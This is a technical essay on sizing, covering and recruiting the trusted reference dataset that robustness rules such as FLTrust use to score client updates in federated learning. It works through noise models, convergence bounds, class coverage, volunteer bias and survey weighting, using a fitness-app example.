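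A client's update is noisy too. If a client trains on a batch of 32 examples with the same $r$, its update's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.49. Because the client's noise is independent of the server's, the cosine between their updates is the product of their cosines with $G$. The third column gives this product, which is the expected trust score for an honest client.

| Examples in the reference | Cosine with the true gradient | Trust score of an honest client | Weight of an informed attacker relative to an honest client |
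|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

A score of 0.35 can be enough because FLTrust divides every score by the total, so a factor that lowers all honest scores equally does not change their relative weights. Honest updates only need to score clearly higher than harmful ones. In a network with 140,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even ten examples would separate an honest update from random noise. A reversed honest update would have a negative cosine and get no weight. The margin is wide, although real gradients are concentrated in fewer directions than this model assumes, which makes chance agreement more common in practice.

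Training on the sample alone is harder than using it to score clients, because after many passes over the same 100 images a network fits their noise as well as their signal. Scoring produces only one number per client, and most of the noise in the reference drops out of that number because it is unrelated to the noise in the client's update. Scoring by loss has the same advantage because, for a small step, the fall in loss on the sample is nearly proportional to the inner product of the update and the reference direction.

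A larger sample may still help against an attacker who knows the reference, as the last column of the table shows. Such an attacker can choose an update with a trust score of about 0.7, the value that maximizes its push perpendicular to the reference. With a ten-example reference, that update gets almost five times the weight of an honest one, because honest updates agree only weakly with such a noisy reference. With 1,000 examples, it gets 1.5 times the weight. Tests with simple attacks such as label flipping would not reveal this benefit, because those attacks do not use the reference.

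The noise also grows relative to the true gradient during training, because the gradient becomes short near the end, when the model fits most of the data. If the gradient shrinks to half its length while the noise stays the same, $r$ rises from 100 to 400, and the cosine for 100 examples falls from 0.71 to 0.45. At a tenth of the original length, the cosine is only 0.10. This could explain why the smaller samples in Shestakov's test were adequate at first and unstable later, but without repeated runs, the pattern could also be due to chance.

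A company could estimate the noise in its own sample by splitting the examples into two random halves and computing a reference gradient from each. In this model, the cosine between the halves is

$$\frac{1}{1+2r/n}$$

For 100 examples and $r=100$, the value is 0.33. If it fell close to zero during training, the company would know that its sample had become too small to guide the remaining rounds.

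### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model, $w^*$. After $t$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert w^t-w^*\rVert\le(1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0-w^*\rVert+\frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$\Delta_1=\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\sqrt{d\log 6+\log\frac{3}{\delta}}$$

Here $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples, $d$ is the number of model parameters and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The constant $\sigma_1$ limits how much the gradient at $w^*$ varies in any one direction. The rate $\rho$ depends on the shape of the loss, the learning rate and a second noise term that also depends on $|D_0|$. If $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, the first part of the bound shrinks toward zero as training continues. More training does not remove the second part, which shrinks only with the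 square root of $|D_0|$.

The proof assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that its slope does not change too abruptly. It also assumes that extreme gradient noise is rare, that each client takes one training step per round, and that all the clients' datasets and the root dataset are drawn independently from the same distribution. None of the six experiments met all these conditions. Five used neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The sixth, on phone activity, used logistic regression, a simpler model with a convex loss, but its clients were 30 people who moved in different ways, so their data did not come from the same distribution.

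The bound is also large. The digit network has about 140,000 parameters if its convolutional layers use no padding. With 100 root examples and 95% confidence, $\Delta_1$ is about 71 times $\sigma_1$. Reducing $\Delta_1$ to $\sigma_1$ would take roughly 500,000 root examples, more than eight times the number of training digits. The phone-activity model has only about 3,400 parameters, but $\Delta_1$ is still 11 times $\sigma_1$. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a sketch model with 12,810 trainable parameters and used 1,000 root images, which makes $\Delta_1$ about 7 times $\sigma_1$.

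The theorem must need a lower limit on the learning rate $\alpha$, which its statement leaves out. With $\alpha=0$ the model would never move, yet the formula would still have it approach $w^*$. Choosing a very small learning rate therefore may not make the bound useful, even though $\alpha$ multiplies the last term.

The theorem also holds for any number of malicious clients, including all of them, so its bound cannot depend on honest clients' contributions and depends only on the root dataset. In the digits experiment, honest clients reduced the error from 21% to 5%. The theorem describes a worst case without their help, so it does not explain why 100 examples worked.

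Shestakov and colleagues' proof for Grad-BANT limits the sample's error directly. If $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients and $f_0$ is the loss on the server's sample, then at every possible model

$$\lVert\nabla f_0-\nabla f\rVert^2\le\eta_0+\eta_1\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2,\qquad \eta_1<1$$

Their theorem assumes neither convexity nor an honest majority. It bounds the average squared length of the true gradient during training. A short gradient means that small changes to the model would barely reduce its loss. When clients send uncompressed updates, the sample adds $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$ to the bound, however long training runs.

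The noise model gives a rough number of examples for this condition. If each example's noise has average squared length $\sigma^2$, a random sample of $n$ examples has $\eta_0$ of about $\sigma^2/n$ and $\eta_1$ near zero, so the remaining part is $2\sigma^2/n$. When the squared length of the true gradient has fallen to that level, $r$ equals $n/2$ and the cosine between the reference and true gradients is about 0.82. A sample of 200 would support the guarantee until $r$ reached 100. This is far fewer than half a million examples, but it is only an estimate. The condition has to hold at every model, and nobody can check it directly without the clients' data.

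Molodtsov and colleagues' theory for BANT separates two kinds of error. The first, $\zeta(N)$, comes from using $N$ examples in place of the full distribution they were drawn from, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, apart from logarithmic factors. The second, $\delta_1$, measures how much the clients' data differ. It enters the final bound as $3\delta_1$ and does not depend on $N$. In this analysis the server acts like one more client with its own distribution, and a larger sample only describes that distribution more precisely. The paper does not derive a recommended number of examples from these terms, but its CIFAR-10 experiment used 500.

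Molodtsov and colleagues also report an error in the proof for Zeno that matters whenever a server reuses a sample. The proof treats the loss on the server's examples as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. This holds for a model chosen without those examples, but not for one that results from scoring with them, because the scores favor updates that happen to suit those examples. A company that keeps the same 200 contributors' recordings for hundreds of rounds would face this problem in every round after the first. Measuring final accuracy on recordings never used for scoring would be safer.

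### Covering every class

A sample can be large enough to reduce noise and still contain no examples of some class. With ten equally common classes, a random sample of 100 examples will miss at least one class less than once in 3,000 samples. With 100 equally common classes, each class has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of being absent, so the sample misses about 37 classes on average. This is one reason to be careful about applying the result for ten digits to tasks with more classes.

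| Random examples | Classes missed on average, out of 10 | Classes missed on average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 37 |
| 200 | almost 0 | 13 |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.7 |

It takes 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a class that makes up 1% of the data, and almost 3,000 for a class that makes up 0.1%. Covering all 100 classes of a dataset with the same confidence takes about 750 draws if each class makes up 1%. Next-word prediction is an extreme case, since every word in the vocabulary is a class. For a word that people type once in every 10,000 words, the same chance would take about 30,000 words of sample text. However, a language model may cope better with a missing word than an image classifier does with a missing class.

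A class missing from the sample biases the reference update against that class. A classifier learns partly by lowering the probability of every label except the correct one. If the sample contains no stair climbing, every recording in it trains the model to predict "climbing stairs" less often. The server then places less trust in clients who supply honest examples of stair climbing.

Shestakov and colleagues tested this with samples of 1,500 images, again with 60% of the clients flipping labels. Here, covering more classes clearly mattered more than having more images. When the images came from only two of the ten classes, accuracy never exceeded 16.0%, not much better than guessing, whereas a sample of 100 images from all ten classes had reached 84.4%.

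Their result for a sample covering only five of the ten classes is harder to interpret. The best accuracy was 82.8%, almost as high as with full coverage, but the final accuracy was 63.6%. They attribute the fall to the missing classes. However, the samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 images in the earlier table covered all ten classes and had similar final accuracies, between 62.2% and 68.3%. The comparison with the complete sample of 1,500 images supports their explanation, but a single run of each is weak evidence when training is this unstable.

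BR-DRAG also lost accuracy when its root dataset lacked three classes that the clients had, but it still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root dataset. This may be because BR-DRAG keeps part of an update that agrees poorly with the reference, whereas FLTrust reduces the weight of the whole update.

If the company knows the classes in advance, it can easily ensure coverage by setting a quota for each one, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did by keeping 100 sketches of each object. The fitness company can ask every contributor to walk, sit, stand and climb stairs. With a quota, 100 examples can cover 100 classes, although one example is an unreliable guide to its class. Quotas do not help with differences the company has not thought to list, such as an unusual way of walking.

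### Why people count more than examples

The calculations so far treat every example as an independent draw, but examples from a consented sample come in groups because each contributor supplies several. Ten recordings of one person's walk share that person's stride, phone and usual pocket, so the tenth adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, $\phi$, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if two examples from one person are no more alike than two from strangers, and 1 if all of a person's examples are identical. If $k$ people supply $m$ examples each, the sample is worth about

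$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\,\phi}$$

independent examples. With $\phi=0.3$, ten examples from each of ten people are worth 100/3.7, or about 27. In the noise model with $r=100$, the cosine between the reference and the true gradient is then 0.46 instead of 0.71.

| Contributors | Examples from each | Total examples | Worth in independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
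| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 637 |

However many examples each person gives, the sample is worth at most $k/\phi$ independent examples. With $\phi = 0.3$, ten people are worth at most 33, so 100 people who give one example each are three times as useful as ten people who give a thousand each. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between tasks. It could be much higher for recordings made in one session, since cutting a two-minute walk into short pieces produces dozens of nearly identical examples.

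The published experiments could not reveal this drawback. Cao's phone-activity sample covered nearly every client, and the test examples came from those same people. In experiments that draw single images at random from a benchmark, there are no contributors to group the images by.

To measure the effect on its own sample, the company could repeat the split-half check with each person's recordings kept together in one half, so that the two reference gradients come from different people. If these gradients agree much less than those from a random split of the recordings, differences between people are limiting the sample, and more recordings from the same contributors will not help much.

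The number of contributors also affects which kinds of people the sample includes. If one user in 100 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 200 contributors has about a 13% chance of including no wheelchair users. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 users, the chance is 82%. Asking each contributor for more recordings does not change either figure.

It makes sense for the fitness company to focus on recruiting people and ask little of each. If 200 contributors each record the four activities once, the company has 800 examples, worth about 420 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and the cosine with the true gradient at $r=100$ is 0.90. Asking for ten recordings of each activity would give the company 8,000 examples and ten times as much personal data to hold, but would raise the cosine only to 0.93. These figures assume that the contributors are a random sample of the app's users,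 which volunteers usually are not.

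## Whether contributors represent the client population

People who agree to share their recordings may differ from the app's other users in what they do, how they do it and which phones they carry. The sample has the wrong class proportions if, for example, contributors mostly send recordings of walking while the average user mostly sits. It lacks a class if nobody sends recordings of stair climbing. It has the wrong inputs if every activity appears in the right proportion but the recordings don't resemble those of many users. For example, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old climbing the same stairs can produce quite different sensor traces. A different phone, a disability or, in a speech model, a dialect can have the same effect.

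The company can find a missing class by looking through its own sample. It can find the other two problems only if it knows something about the data on users' phones, which it cannot see under federated learning.

### Too much of one class

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with lopsided root datasets. They drew a chosen fraction of the examples, called the bias probability, from one class and the rest at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a balanced dataset. At 0.6, a root dataset of 100 examples has 60 from one class and four or five from each of the others.

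The table gives test error in percent. The first number in each cell is the error with no attack and the second is the error under the adaptive attack, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Balanced | Bias 0.4 | Bias 0.6 | Bias 0.8 | Bias 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 90 | 34 / 90 |
| Digits, non-IID | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 11 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
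| Clothing | 11 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 15 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 27 | 21 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Phone activity | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 7 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
| Tissue | 10 / 13 | 11 / 14 | 13 / 89 | 13 / 89 | 89 / 89 |

On CIFAR-10, the error under the adaptive attack rises from 20% at a bias of 0.1 to 27% at 0.4, 68% at 0.6 and 90% at 0.8. At a bias of 0.8, training fails even without an attack.

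On the other datasets, as the bias grows, the defense fails well before accuracy without an attack drops much. With a bias of 0.6, the clothing classifier misclassifies 15% of test pictures when nobody attacks, only four points more than with a balanced root dataset, but 90% under attack. A company that checked its model when nobody was attacking would see a small loss of accuracy and could easily miss that the defense no longer worked.

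The adaptive attack is also not always the most damaging. On the IID digits with a bias of 0.6, it raises the error to 12%, while the Krum attack, which targets a different rule, raises it to 89%. This is another sign that the search for an adaptive attack was too weak, so the second numbers in the table can understate the danger.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong class proportions, because raising the bias also leaves fewer examples of the other classes. At a bias of 0.8, only 20 root examples remain for the other nine classes, and a random draw of 20 leaves out 0.85 classes on average. At 1.0, all nine are missing. A sample of 1,000 examples with a bias of 0.8 would still have about 22 from each of the smaller classes and might do much better, but Cao's group did not vary size and bias together.

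Moderate imbalance may do little harm because, once the model has learned the overrepresented class, examples from that class produce small gradients and the rarer classes supply most of the reference update. That would explain why a bias of 0.4 reduces performance by at most two points when there is no attack.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran a similar test on Purchase-100, a dataset of customer purchases in 100 classes. In their attack, each malicious client pushes its own honest update backward by a limited amount, without coordinating with the others. The last column of the table shows the accuracy under attack, calculated by subtracting the accuracy lost to the attack from the accuracy without it.

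| Bias probability | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, 20% malicious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 43.1 |

Accuracy falls steadily here but never collapses, which is surprising because the root dataset covered so little of the task. Mouri and colleagues call a bias of 0.1 balanced, but with 100 classes a balanced share would be 0.01. Their root dataset normally had 100 examples. If it kept that size in this test, a bias of 0.9 left ten examples for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes were missing. The model still classified 60% of the test examples correctly.

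This is probably because the clients' data were IID. Every honest client had examples of all the classes, so honest updates were similar, and any update that matched the reference on a few classes also carried information about the rest. Cao's digit experiment fits this explanation. When the root dataset contained a single digit and nobody attacked, the error was 34% with IID clients but 80% when each client's data leaned toward one digit. Phones that each record one person's habits are closer to the second case, so the Purchase-100 result is probably too optimistic for the fitness app.

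### The right classes with the wrong inputs

Shestakov and colleagues converted the images in Grad-BANT's sample to grayscale and left the clients' images unchanged. The sample had 1,500 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes, and 60% of the clients flipped labels. The model took 65 rounds to reach 80% accuracy and peaked at 84.0% with the original sample, compared with 78 rounds and a peak of 83.1% with the grayscale one.

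Strong augmentation (heavy random alterations of the pictures) did more damage. The model took 63 rounds to reach 60%, compared with 22 for normal pictures, and peaked at 76.1%. This was still far better than the 16.0% peak for the sample with only two of the ten classes. For this method, a sample with distorted pictures of every class is much more useful than one with normal pictures of only a few classes.

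The fitness company could expect roughly the grayscale result if all its contributors owned one phone model with a slightly unusual sensor. The result is less informative about wheelchair users. All the clients in the experiment had the same kind of pictures, so the altered sample differed equally from every honest client's data. It lowered all the honest scores together and left their relative weights much the same. A sample that resembles only some clients also changes the honest clients' relative weights, but the experiment did not test that case.

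In a separate experiment, Shestakov and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly, giving clients different amounts of data and different mixes of classes. With the most uneven split, Grad-BANT's best accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.2% with no attack and from 86.2% to 74.2% when 60% of clients flipped labels. Some of this loss would occur under any rule, because non-IID data make federated training harder, but the comparison does not include plain averaging. The figures are averages over all test images, so they don't show which clients' images the model got wrong.

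### How honest minorities lose influence

Scoring can exclude a small group with unusual data. As a simplified example, suppose that 1% of the app's users use wheelchairs, that their updates all point in the direction (0, 1), and that everybody else's updates point in the direction (1, 0). If no contributor uses a wheelchair, the reference is (1, 0), so the wheelchair users' updates score zero in every round and the model learns nothing from their phones.

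Including them in proportion to their numbers helps surprisingly little. If 1% of the sample comes from wheelchair users, the reference is (0.99, 0.01). A wheelchair user's update then has a trust score of about 0.01, while everybody else's is almost 1. The group makes up 1% of the clients, and each member has about 1% of the normal weight, so together they have about 0.01% of the total. In general, a group that makes up a share $p$ of both the clients and the sample receives the following share of the total weight:

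$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

A group of 10% gets 1.2% of the weight, and a group of 30% gets about 16%. Scoring by loss has much the same effect.

Wheelchair users would have to supply half of the sample to keep their 1% of the weight in this model. The reference would then be (0.5, 0.5), and everybody would score 0.71. A sample that protects small groups therefore has to overrepresent them, and it can do this for only a limited number of groups at once. With 25 groups whose updates are perpendicular to one another, equal shares of the sample give every honest client a score of 0.2. An attacker who knows the reference can still score 0.7, 3.5 times as much.

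The problem is less severe when updates overlap, as real ones do. Wheelchair users also sit still, and training on their recordings of sitting helps the model work for everybody. If their updates pointed toward (0.6, 0.8), they would score 0.6 even with a reference of (1, 0), and the part specific to wheelchair users would enter the model along with the rest. The company would have to measure this overlap to know how much weight their updates lose.

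Clients missing from the sample can also lose influence when their recordings resemble those in the sample but have different labels. Suppose the app counts wheeling along a street as "walking". A phone in a wheelchair user's lap records no steps, much like a phone in the pocket of somebody who is sitting, and every such recording in the sample is labeled "sitting". The wheelchair user's phone trains the model to label these recordings "walking" instead. Its update may then point away from the reference, in which case FLTrust gives it no weight, just as it would an update from an attacker who flipped those labels.

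The loss of influence can grow during training. As the model improves for most users, the ordinary recordings on a wheelchair user's phone change it less, and the unusual ones account for more of the update. The update then matches the reference less closely, so its score falls.

Overall accuracy would hardly show the harm. If the error rate for wheelchair users rose from 5% to 60%, the error rate across all users would rise by only 0.55 percentage points. The company would see the problem only if it measured accuracy separately for wheelchair users, which requires labeled recordings from some of them.

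### Combining the sample with a majority vote

Since a biased sample gives bad scores, the server could rely on it less when it seems to be biased. One such method gives each client a second score, the confidence score, which does not use the sample. The server sorts the updates into clusters, averages the largest cluster, and takes each update's cosine similarity to that average, again replacing negative values with zero. If $CS_i$ is the confidence score, the client's final weight is proportional to

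$$\gamma\,TS_i+(1-\gamma)\,CS_i$$

The server recalculates $\gamma$ in every round from the middle half of each set of scores. When the middle trust scores are low compared with the middle confidence scores, $\gamma$ falls and the clusters get more weight.

In tests on digits, clothing and small photographs with a minority of malicious clients, this method kept accuracy close to normal even when the root dataset contained only one class. In that case, almost all the trust scores were near zero, so the method in effect ignored the root dataset and followed the largest cluster of clients.

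It therefore needs an honest majority, a requirement FLTrust was meant to avoid. If most clients are malicious and their updates point away from a good reference, most trust scores are low, and the server would reduce the sample's weight when the sample is most needed. The method also does little for the wheelchair users, whose updates differ from both the reference and the largest cluster and so get low scores on both.

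### Who agrees to contribute

None of these experiments used reference data from recruited volunteers. Cao and colleagues took the root examples in their phone-activity test from the clients themselves. They also give Google's employees as an example, but don't report any measurement of how well the employees' typing matched other users'. The evidence on how volunteers differ comes from health research and surveys, so applying it to federated learning is an inference.

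UK Biobank, a large health research database, invited about nine million people aged 40 to 69, and about half a million took part. On average, these volunteers smoke less, live in less deprived areas and die at lower rates than other people their age. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-volunteer effect. A fitness app that asks users for recordings of their exercise could well see a similar effect, because keen walkers and runners may be more willing to contribute than people who rarely exercise.

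Requiring consent also changes who is included in studies based on medical records. Patients who agree to the use of their records often differ from those who refuse in age, sex, education, income or health. The direction of these differences varies between studies, so the company can't apply a standard correction.

In data-donation research, people download their own records from an online service, such as their search or location history, and give them to researchers. Fewer people do this than say they are willing to, and people who worry about privacy are less likely to take part. The users who value federated learning most may therefore be the least likely to contribute data. Making it easier to contribute would help with people who give up halfway, but not with those who object to sharing.

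A large sample does not prevent this kind of bias. *Big data, big problems* (2021) discusses two very large US surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination and were far more biased than a smaller, traditional poll. Their size also made them appear far more precise.

### How a weak correlation becomes a large error

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that explains such failures. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies it to a worldwide COVID-19 survey and gives it in this form:

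$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

The left side is the error, the difference between a trait's average among the $n$ people in the sample and its average among all $N$ people in the population. On the right, $\sigma$ is the trait's standard deviation in the population, and $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between having the trait and being in the sample.

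The identity also shows how many randomly chosen people would give an error of the same typical size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{(N-n)\,\rho^2}$$

For the fitness app, $n$ is 200 and $N$ is one million. If the correlation is 0.005, the 200 contributors carry as much information about the trait as 8 people chosen at random:

$$\frac{200}{999{,}800\times 0.005^2}\approx 8$$

Even a correlation of 0.005 produces a large bias when the sample is such a small part of the population. Suppose that half of all users exercise regularly. The standard deviation is then 0.5, and the error is $0.005\times 70.7\times 0.5$, or about 0.18. About 68% of contributors exercise regularly, compared with 50% of all users, which happens when regular exercisers are about twice as likely to contribute as other users. A random sample of 200 would typically have a correlation of about 0.001 by chance. A correlation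 five times as large reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 25, because the correlation is squared in the formula.

Recruiting more people in the same way would not help. If the company recruited 2,000 contributors and exercisers were still twice as likely to join, 68% of the contributors would still be exercisers, and the sample would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 8 people. In the formula, the correlation rises from 0.005 to about 0.016, which cancels the benefit of the larger sample. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which examines what passively collected data can show about complex social systems, similarly concludes that more data does little to correct biased sampling.

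The company can't calculate the correlation from its sample, because the sample has no information about the people who did not contribute. It needs an outside figure for the whole population, such as the true share of users who exercise. *Big data, big problems* points out that the correlation also leaves out errors that do not come from sampling. If contributors labeled their recordings wrongly, even a perfectly representative sample would give the server a bad reference.

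Meng's identity applies only loosely to gradients, though it holds for any average and therefore for each coordinate of a gradient averaged over users. If the correlation were 0.005 in every coordinate and one user's gradient had a noise-to-signal ratio of 100, the reference from 200 contributors would have a cosine of 0.27 with the true gradient. A reference from 200 randomly chosen users would have a cosine of 0.82.

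But the correlation will differ across coordinates. Contributors may be richer than other users but walk the same way, in which case their wealth does not affect the reference. The gradients also change every round, so a correlation measured at the start of training may not hold later.

The greatest difference is that a survey needs an accurate average, whereas FLTrust only needs honest clients to score clearly higher than malicious ones. The figure of 8 is therefore probably too pessimistic for most users. It may be too optimistic for users who differ from the contributors, because selection error lowers their scores while raising those of clients who resemble the contributors. Random noise in the reference, by contrast, lowers all honest scores by about the same proportion.

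### Quotas and weights

A quota for each activity ensures that none is missing, but asking every contributor for the same four recordings gives the sample the wrong class proportions. If users spend 3% of their recorded time on stairs, a sample that is 25% stairs overrepresents stairs about eightfold.

Group quotas can ensure the sample includes wheelchair users, older people and owners of cheap phones. They also lower the correlation in Meng's formula. If quotas reduced it from 0.005 to 0.002, the 200 contributors would be as informative as about 50 random users instead of 8.

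However, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large. Five age groups, two sexes, three types of phone and two answers to a question about disability make 60 combinations, or about three contributors for each. The company also has to ask people about their disabilities, and the contributors in each group are still volunteers. The wheelchair users who answer a fitness company's request may be athletes, whose movement data is of little use for modeling the movements of an older person in a nursing home.

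Weighting corrects the shares after the company has collected the sample. When the server computes the reference, each example counts in proportion to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The cost is a less precise reference, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. Survey statisticians estimate the worth of a weighted sample as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

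where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Suppose users spend 60% of their recorded time sitting, 25% standing, 12% walking and 3% on stairs, while each activity makes up a quarter of the sample. The weights are then 2.4, 1, 0.48 and 0.12, and 800 recordings are worth about 457.

It is doubtful whether the company should use these weights. They would reduce stair climbing to 3% of the reference, and in the simplified model above, a small share of the reference produces a much smaller share of the total weight. Weighting to match the population could therefore undo the quota's protection of rare activities. The bias experiments do not settle this, because they overrepresented one class and left the others scarce, whereas a quota gives every class plenty of examples and underrepresents the common ones. Until somebody compares population weighting with equal amounts of each activity, equal amounts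 seem safer because they keep every activity in the reference.

Weighting can't help a group with no contributors, since there is no data to weight. When a group has very few contributors, weighting makes the reference sensitive to errors in their data. If the company had two wheelchair users among its 200 contributors and gave them 10% of the total weight, each would count about 11 times as much as any other contributor. One recording with a wrong label could then spoil the reference for the whole group. Recruiting 20 wheelchair users among the 200 would give the group the same share without extra weight, and the reference would depend much less on any one of them.

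### Setting quotas with private statistics

Quotas and weights depend on knowing what the population is like. The company can get some of this information without collecting anybody's recordings. In a method called randomized response, the server asks each phone a yes-or-no question, such as whether its owner is over 70. The phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone answers truthfully, and if it lands tails, the phone answers yes or no at random. No single answer reveals much about the owner, because about a quarter of the phones with younger owners also answer yes.

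The server can still work out the total. If a share $\lambda$ of the phones answer yes, the estimated share of owners over 70 is

$$\frac{\lambda-0.25}{0.5}$$

If a group makes up 1% of users, the standard error of its estimated share is about 0.09 percentage points with a million phones, which is precise enough to set a quota. With 10,000 phones, the standard error is about 0.9 points, almost as large as the share itself. The method therefore suits an app with many users better than a group of hospitals.

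Such statistics would also supply the outside figure that Meng's formula requires. The company could compare the contributors' age, phone models and usual activities with those of all users, and estimate how strongly each trait correlates with contributing. If the two groups differed widely on a trait, the company could recruit more of the underrepresented users.

The method covers only what a phone can report. A phone can report its model and the counts of the labels it trains on, but it can report that its owner uses a wheelchair only if the app has asked. The reports also don't show how the recordings differ. Even with a perfect count of wheelchair users, the company would need recordings from some of them for the reference to include any information about how they move.

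Malicious clients can also answer. If 1% of the phones are malicious and always answer yes, the estimate for a group that makes up 1% of the honest users rises to about 2.5%. If 10% are malicious, it rises to about 16%. Attackers could distort the company's quotas this way before training begins, so the company should check surprising figures against another source, such as sales data for phone models or a national census for age.

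## How the sample is recruited, labeled and kept clean

Once the fitness company has set its quotas, it has to recruit people and record their movements with correct labels. Recordings of everyday life resemble the data on clients' phones, but the company often can't tell how to label them. If the company tells people what to do, it knows the label, but they may not move as they normally would.

### One recording, from invitation to use

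Suppose the company invites a woman from an age group with too few contributors, and she accepts. The app asks her to put the phone in her usual pocket and climb a flight of stairs. It records the motion sensors for 15 seconds and labels the recording "climbing stairs". A friend films the climb so that someone can confirm the label later. The app then shows her everything it would send, including the video and the phone's model. She can delete or repeat the recording, and nothing leaves the phone until she approves it.

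The server files the upload under a number instead of the contributor's name. Two reviewers watch the video and confirm the label, and then the company deletes the video. The recording then joins the sample and helps score clients until a newer one replaces it.

The contributor number lets the company limit how many recordings she supplies, delete them if she withdraws, and keep them in the same set when it divides the data. Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech, places each speaker in only one of the training, development and test sets, because testing on familiar voices would skew the results (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). The fitness company could recruit 40 extra contributors and use their recordings only to measure final accuracy.

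A company that already owns clean data can skip most of these steps. Perifanis and Pavlidis held back some of the images from the provider's central training. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also allows for a trusted client that temporarily acts as the server. That could suit a group of hospitals, but a network of a million anonymous phones has no obvious client to trust.

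### What earlier projects collected

The closest precedent for the fitness app is the phone-activity dataset that Cao's group used to test FLTrust. To build it, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 (*A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, 2013). Each wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist and twice followed a 192-second script of standing, sitting, lying down, walking and using stairs. *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues, reports that the researchers filmed the sessions and labeled the data by hand from the video.

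The dataset has 10,299 examples, or about 343 per person, but each covers only 2.56 seconds and shares half its readings with the next. Everyone wore the same model of phone on the same part of the body and followed a script in a laboratory, although Cao and colleagues present the dataset as a real-world federated scenario with data from users' own smartphones. FLTrust's good result on this data therefore provides little evidence of how well scoring works when people use different phones and carry them in different places.

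Common Voice openly recruits volunteers, who read sentences aloud on a website or in an app. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. By 2019 the project had 58,250 voices and 2,508 hours of speech, but participation was very uneven across languages, with 39,577 voices in English and two in Votic, a nearly extinct language.

Open recruitment can also be slow for months and then suddenly fast. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026) describes a collection that grew from nine speakers in March 2024 to 971 three months later. The jump coincided with coverage by the Pashto service of the broadcaster Voice of America, and the website had not changed. A company that needs 200 contributors by a certain date can't rely on a jump like this.

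Opt-in users can supply far more data than a root dataset needs. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word model on text from Gboard users who had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. The training set had about 7.5 billion sentences, and the test and evaluation sets had 25,000 each. Google removed identifying information and cut the text into short phrases, so the average sentence had 4.1 words.

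Hard's group also trained the same kind of model by federated learning and compared the two. On the opt-in snippets, the top suggestion was right 16.5% of the time for the model trained on snippets and 16.4% for the federated one. On text stored on users' phones, the figures were 15.0% and 15.8%. The federated model's small advantage on the phones therefore did not appear on the opt-in snippets, even though real users had typed the snippets. One likely reason is that the snippets came only from Google's apps, whereas 16% of the text on the phones came from social media.

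This is modest evidence against opt-in samples. The gap is only slightly larger than the margins of error, and the two models used different training algorithms. To score clients, the server only has to detect much larger differences, such as the one between an honest update and a reversed one. Opt-in snippets would probably be good enough for that, but Hard and colleagues did not use them to score updates.

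The precedent for using employees' data is weaker than the FLTrust paper suggests. The paper claims that Google's employees typed a root dataset, citing an April 2017 Google blog post, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017). The post mentions neither employees' typing nor a root dataset. It describes a test in which Gboard suggested search queries and each phone learned from whether its owner clicked on them. McMahan and Ramage also tell developers to expect to work with "no direct access to or labeling of raw data", which is nearly the opposite of collecting a root dataset. Google's employees may still have typed such data, but the post is not evidence that they did.

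The table compares the four groups of contributors. The ratings are judgments based partly on these projects, since none of them compared the groups directly.

| Contributors | Realism | Label quality | Speed | Cost | Exposure to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
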